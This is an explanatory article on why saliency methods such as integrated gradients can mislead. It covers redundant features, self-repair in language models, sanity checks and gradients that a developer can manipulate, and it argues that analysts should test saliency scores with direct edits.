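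Many of the highest scores fell on tokens with little meaning, such as indentation, line breaks and punctuation, as well as on the words of the question. To test this finding in the original models, without the small network, the researchers copied the internal states at these positions from a run with one prompt into a run with the other. This removed 16.2% of the difference between the two runs for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Across the sets of tokens they tried, copying the same number of randomly chosen positions had an effect 2.3 to 8.1 times smaller.

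Zhang and colleagues treated scores on punctuation and common words in their irrelevant text as errors. They may have been right about the password prompts, but a model can carry information at tokens that look meaningless to a reader. An analyst needs to edit those tokens, or the model's internal states at their positions, before concluding that the scores are wrong.

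## Features that duplicate or depend on each other

An edit can leave the output unchanged even when the saliency method was right to score the feature as important. Suppose a passage states twice that a meeting is on Tuesday, and a language model has to name the day. Deleting either sentence alone doesn't change the answer because the other still gives the day, although the answer depends entirely on the two sentences together. An analyst who edits one sentence at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

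The opposite happens when features work only in combination. To answer "Where does Anna's manager work?", a model may need both "Anna's manager is Ben" and "Ben works in Oslo". Deleting either sentence removes the answer, so each seems to account for the whole answer.

### Two models with the same scores

Two small functions reproduce these cases. AND, $f = ab$, outputs 1 only if both features are 1. OR, $f = a + b - ab$, outputs 1 if at least one of them is. Both functions output 1 at the input $(1, 1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$.

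AND is the product $x_1 x_2$ from the discussion of symmetry, where IG gave each feature one half. For OR, $a$ and $b$ both equal $\alpha$ on IG's straight path, so the slope with respect to $a$ is $1 - b = 1 - \alpha$. Since $a$ travels a distance of 1, its score is

$$\int_0^1 (1 - \alpha)\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The same calculation gives $b$ one half. The two models therefore have the same scores, but they respond very differently to edits:

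| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| IG score of each feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in output when one feature is set to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drop in output when both are set to 0 | 1 | 1 |

The scores in the first row are identical, so you can't work out the last two rows from them. Shapley values are also one half throughout. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that they divide each interaction equally among the features in it. AND is a single interaction worth 1, so each feature gets half. In OR, each feature is worth 1 by itself, and an interaction of −1 corrects for counting the same thing twice, so each feature gets $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that two AI models that always give identical responses also get a Shapley value of one half each, even though the group would lose nothing by removing just one of them.

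Editing one feature at a time can miss features that the model uses. If a model computes $a$ OR $b$ and both are 1, setting $a$ to 0 doesn't change the output, just as if the model didn't use $a$. Integrated gradients (IG) distinguishes these cases by giving an unused feature a score of 0 and each feature of OR a score of 0.5. So a feature's high score may be right even when editing that feature alone has no effect.

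### Copies in the data

Two features can also duplicate each other in the data even if the model uses only one of them. If $a$ and $b$ are always equal, then the models $f = a$, $f = b$ and $f = a$ OR $b$ give the same output on every real input. Only an edit that makes $a$ and $b$ differ can distinguish these models.

Copying a feature can change saliency scores without changing predictions. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) adds an exact copy of each feature a malware detector uses. With LightGBM, a program that builds models from decision trees, about half of the original features' SHAP credit moved to the copies. With XGBoost, a similar program, some groups of features lost more than 80% of their credit, while a few gained slightly. An analyst who edits only features above a fixed score could miss an important one because the dataset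 contains a copy of it.

Some methods give a feature no credit for information that other features already contain. *MCIR* (2026) compares each feature with a chosen set of neighbours and gives it a score of zero if they determine its value. If two copies of a feature are each other's neighbours, both score zero. Otherwise, the choice of neighbours determines which copy keeps the credit. *MinShap* (2026) distinguishes how much a feature contributes to a prediction from whether it is redundant once all the others are known. An input to an OR function both contributes and is redundant, so a single number can't measure both.

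### Removing a set and keeping it alone

Two measurements can separate these cases. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, define them for a set of features $S$:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } S),$$
$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(\text{only } S).$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the model's predicted class. High comprehensiveness means that the output depends on $S$. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value is the good result. A value of 0 means that $S$ alone preserves the output.

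The table gives both measurements for the set that contains only $a$, at the input $(1, 1)$.

| Model | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Role of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f = a$ | 1 | 0 | Necessary and sufficient |
| AND | 1 | 1 | Necessary but not sufficient |
| OR | 0 | 0 | Sufficient but not necessary |
| $f = b$ | 0 | 1 | Neither |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency together distinguish all four cases. Comprehensiveness alone gives the same result for OR as for a model that ignores $a$, and sufficiency alone gives the same result for OR as for a model that uses only $a$.

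DeYoung and colleagues applied the measurements to a saliency ranking by averaging them over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They tested several rankings on classifiers built on BERT, including one from LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. The table shows the results for film reviews and for e-SNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

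| Ranking | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On film reviews, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both low for gradients and LIME, as in OR. The top words alone were nearly enough for the classifier, but removing them changed its output little. This makes sense because the reviews average 774 tokens and a reviewer usually expresses the same opinion many times. The e-SNLI texts average only 16 tokens, and with LIME's ranking both numbers are much higher, which is closer to AND. Much of the low comprehensiveness on film reviews probably comes from repetition, so that number alone doesn't show that saliency failed. These are averages over many texts, and heavy cutting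 may also affect the classifier's output for other reasons.

### Editing groups

Editing features together can show which ones work together, but testing every combination of $k$ features takes $2^k$ runs because each feature can be kept or removed. That is 4 runs for two features, 1,024 for ten and more than a billion for thirty.

An analyst can often answer a narrower question instead. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) formalises one, which is the smallest number of features that must change to change the output. When both inputs are true, that number is one for AND and two for OR. In a 50-word text, testing every pair of words takes 1,225 runs, and every group of three takes 19,600.

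Saliency may narrow the search further. Suppose the model's output on a 50-word text is 1 if either of two particular words is present and 0 otherwise. IG gives those two words 0.5 each and the other 48 words 0, so the analyst needs only four runs to test every combination of the two. Deleting one word at a time would not identify the two words, because no single deletion changes the output.

This advantage shrinks as the number of copies grows. If any one of $n$ features is enough for the output, IG gives each a score of $1/n$. Ten sentences that state the same fact score 0.1 each, and may all rank below a minor detail that scores 0.2. Grouping sentences with the same meaning before scoring them would avoid this, but the analyst would first have to notice the repetition.

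IG can also give important features a score of zero. The function $f = a + b - 2ab$ outputs 1 if exactly one feature is 1. At $(1, 1)$ it outputs 0, the same as at the baseline. The slope with respect to each feature along the path is $1 - 2\alpha$, which averages zero, so both features score 0. Yet removing either one raises the output to 1. An analyst who edits only high-scoring features would miss this effect.

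Another way to search is to delete words at random, each with probability $p$, many times over, and compare the average output when word $a$ is present with the average when it is absent. In OR, $a$ affects the output only when $b$ is missing, so the difference is $p$. In AND, $a$ affects the output only when $b$ is present, so the difference is $1 - p$. The two differences are equal at $p = 0.5$, but at $p = 0.1$ they are 0.1 and 0.9. Trying two deletion rates can therefore both find the words and show how they combine. This method also fails when there are many copies, because with ten of them the difference is $p^9$, or about 0.002 at $p = 0.5$.

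In practice, gradients have not reliably identified important groups of words. In Hase and colleagues' comparison, a gradient-based search was among the methods that didn't consistently beat random search. Their local search beat the next best method by up to 17 points of comprehensiveness. This may be because it measures whole sets of words, so it can find words that matter only in combination.

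### Questions reduced to one word

An older experiment shows how misleading the label "unimportant" can be. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, deleted the words with the lowest scores and watched how long a model kept its answer. They called the procedure input reduction:

1. Score each word by how much deleting it would lower the model's confidence in its answer. They estimated this from the gradient, by taking its dot product with the word's embedding.
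2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Score the remaining words again, and repeat for as long as the answer stays the same.

To find even shorter inputs, they also ran a wider search that could delete any of the five lowest-scoring words at each step. They tested models that answer questions about a passage, judge how two sentences are related, or answer questions about a photograph. They shortened only the question in the question-answering tasks and only the second sentence in the sentence-pair task.

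| Original | Reduced | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" | "did" | 0.78 → 0.91 |
| "Two man is dancing on the street" | "dancing" | 0.98 → 0.71 |
| "What color is the flower?" | "flower?" | 0.83 → 0.82 |

These texts started with five to seven words and shrank to one. The average remaining length was 2.3 words for passages, 1.5 for sentence pairs and 2.3 for photographs.

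The researchers then checked whether the shortened texts still made sense to people, using 200 examples per task that the models had answered correctly. For questions about passages, people's score fell from 81% with the original questions to 32% with the shortened ones. For questions about photographs, it fell from 76% to 41%. For sentence pairs, the drop depended on the correct label and was largest, from 76% to 28%, when the first sentence implied the second. People also compared each shortened text with one of the same length made by deleting random words, and showed little consistent preference.

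Feng and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that models are overconfident because they are never trained to lower their confidence on nonsense. The second is that removing a single word can abruptly change the importance scores. In the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important in one step. Similarly, in AND, the effect of $a$ drops from 1 to 0 when $b$ is removed. In OR, removing $b$ raises the effect of $a$ from 0 to 1.

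To test the first explanation, the researchers trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced texts. The average reduced question about a passage then grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and one question that had been reduced to "did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on?" Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. Training on randomly shortened texts did not have this benefit. Overconfidence on nonsense is probably only part of the explanation, because a model with a different design made the same prediction on 81% of 150 reduced sentences. Both models may have learned the same shortcuts from the data, such as associating certain words with "contradiction".

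The experiment also doesn't show that "did" was responsible for the original answer. The model may have guessed the answer from the passage alone, as the photograph network in Mudrakarta and colleagues' word-dropping test kept some of its accuracy without any question. Comparing "did" with an empty question would help settle this. The search looks for the shortest text that keeps the answer the same, so it favours odd inputs on which the model happens to be confident.

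A low score therefore shows, at most, that the model's output doesn't depend on a word while the other words are present. For example, one passage said that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" had the lowest score. Without it the question has two possible answers, but the model still chose Stanford with about the same confidence. The low score was correct in that sense, but it didn't show that the word was irrelevant to the question or that it would stay unimportant once other words were removed.

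### Backups inside the network

Philosophers call a result overdetermined when several causes are each enough to produce it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that overdetermination is common in neural networks and is a basic problem for methods that explain them through edits. In its main example, a network copies an input $X$, either 0 or 1, to two internal components, $A$ and $B$, and outputs their OR, which is 1 if either component is 1.

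A common way to test a proposed explanation is to switch off everything it leaves out and see whether the network still gives the same outputs. Here, "only $A$", "only $B$" and "both" all pass. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't single one out, because "only $A$" and "only $B$" are equally simple.

A different edit starts by setting $X$ to 0, so that both components are 0. Forcing $A$ to 1 then changes the output to 1, which "only $B$" fails to predict. Forcing $B$ to 1 instead rules out "only $A$" in the same way. For a text, the corresponding edit starts with neither of the two sentences about Tuesday and adds them one at a time. Adding a feature can therefore reveal an influence that removing it does not. The paper warns that in a large network, where backups may operate only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which edits will expose them.

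Language models contain backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, and measured the change in the logit of the model's preferred token in two ways. The direct effect counts only what the layer adds to the logit, while the total effect also includes the responses of later layers.

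For most prompts and layers, the total effect of replacing an attention layer's output was smaller than the layer's direct effect on the preferred token's logit, even though the damage should also disrupt later layers. After the replacement, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late layers that normally push the logit down pushed less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer there adds 1.0 to the logit, replacing its output might lower the logit by only 0.3.

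*Dead Salmons* counts self-repair as overdetermination. In OR, both features are active from the start and deserve equal credit for the output, but in self-repair the backup may do little until the first layer fails. The first layer therefore arguably deserves most of the credit for the original output, even though replacing it changes little. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a small effect as proof that a component is unimportant, and suggest that more important components may be better protected.

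Redundancy can also involve more than two features. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), researchers switched off groups of three related features inside a model of cell biology. The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the three separate effects in 94.1% of 5,000 measurements, and larger in 0.14%. Once two features were off, switching off the third usually made almost no difference. OR-like combinations were therefore far more common than AND-like ones, though this is partly to be expected of features in the same biological pathway.

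### Components that gradients miss

Gradients are popular for searching inside networks because there are so many components to test. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in a Chinchilla model with 70 billion parameters. Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from another prompt and reruns the rest of the model, so testing them all would take 2.7 billion runs. Attribution patching estimates every effect from two forward passes and one backward pass:

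$$\text{estimated effect of } n = (n_{\text{other}} - n_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the target output and the gradient comes from the original prompt. Kramár and colleagues found two ways in which this estimate can come out close to zero for a component that matters.

Saturation is one reason a gradient can misestimate the effect of patching. A model computes a token's attention weight by passing a match score through a curve that flattens near 0 and 1. If patching lowers the score from 6 to −1, the attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.27, a change of −0.73. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the change is $-7 \times 0.0025$, or about −0.02. Recalculating the attention weight exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, avoids this error.

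The gradient estimate can also fail when effects cancel. A component may raise the output directly and lower it through later layers. Suppose these effects are 1.00 and −0.95, for a true total of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by just 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. Self-repair can produce such opposing effects. To reduce the problem, the researchers repeat the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results. Effects that cancel in one estimate can then show up in another.

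Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching's estimates only to decide which components to patch first. False alarms do little harm because patching exposes them, but misses are more serious because nobody patches a component that ranks near the bottom. On Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most influential components with less computation than any alternative they tried. Gradients did worse in Hase and colleagues' search for groups of words, but the tasks differ. Kramár and colleagues were looking for individual components, not groups, and patching a single neuron is a small change, which a gradient can predict fairly well.

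Patching random groups of the remaining components gives an estimate of how large an effect the ranking might have missed. The calculation assumes that the effects of components roughly add up. Two components that back each other up violate this assumption, and each can have no effect when patched alone. A low limit on missed effects therefore doesn't rule out missed pairs.

### After an edit with no effect

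If a well-controlled edit does not change the output, the feature was not necessary for the output on that input, given the replacement used and everything else left unchanged. The feature may still be sufficient by itself, or belong to a group that is necessary. The edit may also have been too small, as with the function $f_2$, whose output did not change until $x$ fell below 0.5. The next edit to try depends on which explanation the analyst suspects.

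| Possible reason for no effect | Edit that would test it |
|---|---|
| Another feature supplies the same information | Remove both, then put each one back alone |
| The replacement was too similar to the original | Use a replacement with a clearly different meaning or value |
| A later layer compensates for the change | Repeat the edit inside the network with later layers held at their original values |
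| The feature matters only in a different context | Repeat the edit on inputs where the other features differ |

If removing both features changes the output, the second feature may have been responsible alone, so the analyst also has to remove that one separately. A larger edit also does more general damage, so it needs a control edit to an unrelated group of the same size. In the example about Tuesday, the result would be convincing if the model answered correctly with either sentence, failed with neither, and still answered correctly when two unrelated sentences were removed instead.

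If none of these edits changes the output, it is more likely that the model ignores the feature and that its high score was wrong. Proving that the model ignores the feature is much harder. *Additive Models Explained* calls a feature redundant only if changing it does not alter the output on any input. Neither feature of OR is redundant by this definition, because $a$ decides the output whenever $b$ is 0, and vice versa.

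## Saliency maps that do not reflect the model

A saliency map can look convincing even when it contains almost no information about the network. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, will outline the bird in a photograph without using a network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) found that such outlines looked strikingly similar to the maps from some popular saliency methods. Anyone who expects a classifier to rely on the bird could accept either the outline or the saliency map as an explanation.

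Editing the photograph might not expose the mistake. Covering the outlined bird probably changes the classifier's answer, and covering a random patch of sky probably doesn't, so the edge detector would outperform a random control. A stricter control is to cover whatever the edge detector selects. A saliency map that predicts the effects of edits no better than the edge detector does adds no information beyond what is in the photograph.

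### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a saliency method depends on the network it is supposed to explain. The first replaces the network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what the network has learned, and then recomputes the map. They did this to Inception v3, an image classifier, in 17 stages, working back from the output to the input. They also randomised each layer on its own, and repeated the test on small networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

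The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of those labels. This network performs no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the real labels. The researchers ran this test on the digit and clothing images.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
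|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more broken up |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes but still highlights plausible parts |
| IG, and gradient multiplied by input | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but replaces negative values with zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. This makes the maps cleaner. An earlier theoretical analysis concluded that the method partly reconstructs the input image. A developer couldn't use such a map to find a fault in Inception v3, because the map would look much the same if the network had learned nothing.

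### Why IG maps keep the shape of the input

In the IG maps, the bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. The reason is the factor $x_i - x_i'$, which multiplies the averaged gradient. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = w_i\,(x_i - x_i').$$

Randomising the model changes $w_i$ but not $x_i - x_i'$. Here is an image with four pixels and a black baseline of 0:

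| Pixel | Brightness | Trained weight | Trained score | Random weight | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | −1.2 | −1.08 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A heat map that ignores signs shows pixels 2 and 3 as bright for both models, even though the models are unrelated. Making pixel 2 black distinguishes them, because this edit lowers the trained model's output by 0.9 and raises the random model's output by 1.08.

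Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of IG, objected that Adebayo and colleagues had dropped the signs of the scores and counted pixels that must score zero when measuring similarity. They were answering an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), and looked only at IG on handwritten digits.

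Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, IG gives all of them a score of zero for any network, and these shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. If a share $z$ of the pixels score zero in both maps and the other unsigned scores are unrelated, the correlation is about

$$\frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}.$$

This correlation is 0.86 when half of the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80% are, so the high correlation in the workshop paper was almost inevitable.

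When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, randomising the output layer alone lowered the correlation to about 0.4. The remaining similarity comes from the input, since multiplying the same images by two unrelated random vectors gave a correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero. The sum of the scores also approached zero, as completeness requires when a network no longer favours the original label. Heat maps hide this drop because the software rescales each one to full brightness.

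The two sides mostly agree about the numbers. The full paper by Adebayo and colleagues also reports that the signed correlation drops to zero almost immediately. The two sides disagree about how much this helps someone looking at the map. Shared zeros can't explain why the bird stayed visible in ordinary photographs, where few pixels exactly match the baseline. Sundararajan and Taly accept that visualisations need more work and say they have not shown saliency methods to be trustworthy. An analyst who uses IG to choose edits should therefore work from the signed scores and their total, not from the look of the map.

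### When the obvious region is also the right one

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images distorted the results. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may respond mainly to the digit, and a trained network should too, so their maps could be similar and both correct. Many ImageNet photographs also contain one centred object.

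To separate the obvious region from the correct one, they designed new tasks:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network had to name the digit and another had to name the addition.
- They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The network had to name the object from one group of five classes, which included espresso, and ignore the object from the other group.

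On these tasks, the guided backpropagation maps for trained networks differed clearly from those for random ones. In the espresso and baboon example, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map highlighted both.

This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, but not that it does so on ordinary photographs, where people usually apply it and where it failed the original test. The evidence is also limited to example maps from guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, without a measure of similarity. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the weight test may be too weak to choose between methods, because both methods pass their version of it.

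Their paired photographs would also make good edit tests. Covering the espresso and covering the baboon do similar damage to the picture, but only covering the espresso should affect the model's output. An edge detector would mark both objects, wrongly including the baboon.

Researchers still use the weight test, and sometimes infer too much from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, finds that the maps change a lot, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But a useless method that fed the weights into a random number generator would also pass, because its map would change completely whenever the weights changed. The test can rule out a method that ignores the weights, but showing that a map is right requires other evidence, such as the results of edits.

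### Maps that change when the answer doesn't

The opposite failure is a map that changes while the model's behaviour stays the same. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) compares two networks that classify handwritten digits. One receives brightness values from 0 to 1, and the other receives the same images with 1 subtracted from every value. The researchers adjusted the second network's constants to cancel the shift, so both networks give the same output for every image.

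Two one-pixel models, $f_1(x) = 3x$ and $f_2(x) = 3x + 3$, show what happens to the scores. The second model's input is shifted down by 1, so a pixel with brightness 0.2 enters it as −0.8, and both models output 0.6.

| Method | $f_1$ at 0.2 | $f_2$ at −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.6 | −2.4 |
| IG with baseline 0 | 0.6 | −2.4 |
| IG with a black baseline | 0.6 | 0.6 |

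The number 0 stands for black in the first model and white in the second, so this is a case of the baseline dependence described earlier. Kindermans and colleagues then added a fixed checkerboard to every image instead of a constant, and a checkerboard appeared in the IG map with every baseline they tried. They conclude that IG is unreliable unless the baseline suits the transformation. However, adding the same checkerboard to the baseline avoids the problem, because it makes the two calculations identical.

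Edits need the same care. Making the pixel black has an effect of 0.6 in both models. Writing the number 0 into the pixel has an effect of 0.6 in the first model, where 0 means black, and −2.4 in the second, where 0 means white.

A very small change to the input can also change the map. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a small classifier had labelled correctly and altered each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The pictures looked the same to people, and the classifier kept its answers. Yet even when the researchers moved each value up or down by 8 at random, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This was true of plain gradients, IG and DeepLIFT.

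Random changes mostly left the overall shape of the map intact, so scores for whole regions are probably more stable than scores for single pixels. Deliberate changes had a larger effect, and in one picture of a trailer truck they moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it. IG was the hardest of the three methods to disturb, but deliberate changes altered its maps too.

Tiny changes can have this effect because they add up. If an image has 150,000 colour values, each weighted 0.01 or −0.01, then changing every value by 0.01 in the right direction changes the weighted sum by 15. That can push a network into a region where its slopes are different. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the saliency methods still work correctly, since each map describes the network at its own input, and they attribute the fragility to the network.

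Two correct maps of the function $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ can disagree completely, for example when $x_2$ rises from 0.99 to 1.01 while $x_1$ stays at 1.00.

| Quantity | Input (1.00, 0.99) | Input (1.00, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| IG with a baseline of (0, 0) | 1.00 and 0 | 0 and 1.01 |
| Effect of setting each feature to 0 | 0.01 and 0 | 0 and 0.01 |

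Both saliency methods shift all the importance from $x_1$ to $x_2$, but the edit effects change by only 0.01. The edit effects also show that either feature can nearly replace the other, which neither saliency map shows. In general, if a small change to the input moves the output by at most $\eta$, both with and without the edit, the edit effect changes by at most $2\eta$.

An attacker may keep the output the same only for the unedited image, so the attack could still change the effect of an edit. But a doctor who runs the edit will at least see how the network responds to it on this particular scan. This matters if the doctor would otherwise rely on the map to decide where to take a biopsy, a danger that Ghorbani and colleagues point out.

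### Gradients built to mislead

A developer could also hide a model's faults from an auditor. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) combined a text classifier with a second network whose output is nearly constant but whose gradients are large for irrelevant words. The combined model makes almost the same predictions as the original classifier, but its gradients come mostly from the second network.

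A small function shows how this is possible:

$$f(a, b) = a + 0.01\sin(1000b).$$

At the input $(1, 1)$, the slope for $a$ is 1 and the slope for $b$ is about 5.6, so a gradient map ranks $b$ first. But setting $b$ to 0 changes the output by only 0.008, while setting $a$ to 0 changes it by 1. The second term rises and falls so quickly that it has steep slopes without ever becoming large.

Wang and colleagues applied the idea to BERT. The combined model gave the same answer as the original for 99% of texts when judging sentiment and for 98% when judging whether one sentence implies another. In the sentiment task, the first word had the highest gradient score in 8.3% of texts before the manipulation and 99.5% after it.

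IG was affected much less, with the corresponding share rising only from 2.2% to 2.8%. By completeness, a decoy whose output hardly changes can add little to the total of the IG scores. This protection is limited, because IG also runs the model on unnatural blends of text and baseline. When the researchers first trained the original model to have smaller gradients, the first word ranked top in 47.8% of cases even with IG.

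Edit effects stay accurate for a simple reason. Write the combined model as $f + g$, where $g$ is the decoy, and let $x_e$ be the edited input. The edit effect is

$$[f(x) - f(x_e)] + [g(x) - g(x_e)].$$

The first bracket is the original model's edit effect. The second is close to zero if the decoy's output is nearly the same for both inputs.

In one of their tests, a model trained on data in which few surgeons were women classified biographies as those of surgeons or physicians. Plain gradients gave gender pronouns 15% more importance than the average word before the manipulation and 56% less after it. An auditor who looked only at the gradients could conclude that the model ignored gender. Swapping "he" and "she" and running the model again would still expose the bias.

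The manipulation does harm searches that use gradients to decide what to edit. Wang and colleagues tried a program that replaces the word with the steepest gradient, then the next steepest, until the model's answer flips. With the original sentiment model, one replacement flipped the answer for 31.7% of texts. With the decoy on the first word, it took two replacements to flip about the same share, because the program wasted its first on the decoy. When the decoy covered all common words, such as "the" and "of", the program became nearly useless. Each edit still gave a correct result, but the program picked the wrong words to edit because it relied on the manipulated gradients.

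An auditor who suspects manipulation should therefore choose some edits without gradients, for example by masking each word in turn. The edited texts should also look natural, because a dishonest developer could train a model to respond differently to strings of masks. Wang and colleagues expect each kind of analysis to have its own weaknesses.

### Shortcuts planted in text

Many faults that developers look for are shortcuts, cues that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to the task. For example, a classifier might detect a disease from a hospital's tag on the X-ray. Saliency maps have exposed such faults, but different methods often point to different features. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

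In a film review examined by Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, the word "eastwood" received the highest score from one gradient method, the lowest from two other methods and a middling one from integrated gradients (IG). A developer who wanted to know whether the model associated certain names with good films could not have found out from these maps. Replacing "eastwood" with another name would have been more useful.

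To find out which methods can be trusted, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in two sets of film reviews and one set of comments labelled for toxicity. They did this by adding 20% more examples in which made-up tokens determined the label.

| Shortcut | Rule | Edit that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | One token means label 0, another means label 1 | Replace one with the other |
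| Token in context | The same tokens count only if a third token is present | Remove the third token |
| Ordered pair | The token that comes first gives the label | Swap the two tokens |

These edits work best on a text whose meaning contradicts the shortcut, because the rest of the text then doesn't support the shortcut's answer.

The researchers then confirmed that the models used the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, models trained on the altered data reached at least 99.7% accuracy, while models trained on the original data reached 50%, the same as guessing. Training on the altered data lowered average accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

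Because the researchers knew which tokens had been planted, they could check whether each saliency method ranked those tokens highest. Some of the most popular methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while one that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well on BERT. Results also depended on details such as whether the target output was a raw score or a probability. The researchers tested eight versions of IG, one for each combination of two target outputs, two baselines and two step counts (100 or 1,000).

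Bastings and colleagues therefore advise developers to plant the kind of shortcut they are worried about and use the saliency method that finds it. This advice is sound and more useful than their ranking of methods, since the BERT and LSTM classifiers they tested are small and old. But following it for a large language model requires an extra round of training, and the developer has to know what kind of shortcut to plant.

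### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later examined that assumption in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. Nobody has told her that the network relies on a hospital tag, and they ask whether explanations would alert her.

They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In the training images for one class, they added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the added cue, they used an edit:

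$$\text{reliance} = P\big(\text{answer is } j \text{ after adding the cue} \mid \text{answer was not } j \text{ before}\big),$$

where $j$ is the class that had the cue in training. They counted a network as relying on a cue if this probability was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. The researchers thus treated the edit as the truth and judged the explanations against it.

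They compared the maps from the two kinds of network in three ways. On images with the cue, they checked whether the faulty network's map highlighted it. On images without the cue, they checked whether the faulty network's map looked different from the normal network's. They also checked whether the normal network's map wrongly highlighted the cue.

Saliency methods, including IG, could detect the tag and the stripes in images that contained them, but were less effective at detecting the blur. They also wrongly highlighted cues that the normal network didn't use. On images without a cue, the maps did not reliably distinguish a faulty network from a normal one.

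The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some saw saliency maps, some saw other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions. The researchers divided participants into two groups and warned only one about possible shortcuts. None of the explanations helped the unwarned group detect the faulty models. In the warned group, only a method that tests concepts named in advance helped, and only for visible cues.

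Edits would solve some of these problems but not all:

| Situation | Saliency map | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| The user suspects a visible cue | Often highlights it, if the image contains it | Adding the cue confirms that the model uses it |
| The user suspects a blurred background | Often unclear | Blurring the background tests it directly |
| The model ignores a striking cue | May highlight it anyway | Removing the cue has no effect, which exposes the false alarm |
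| Nobody suspects the cue | No help if the image lacks it | Nobody knows which edit to make |

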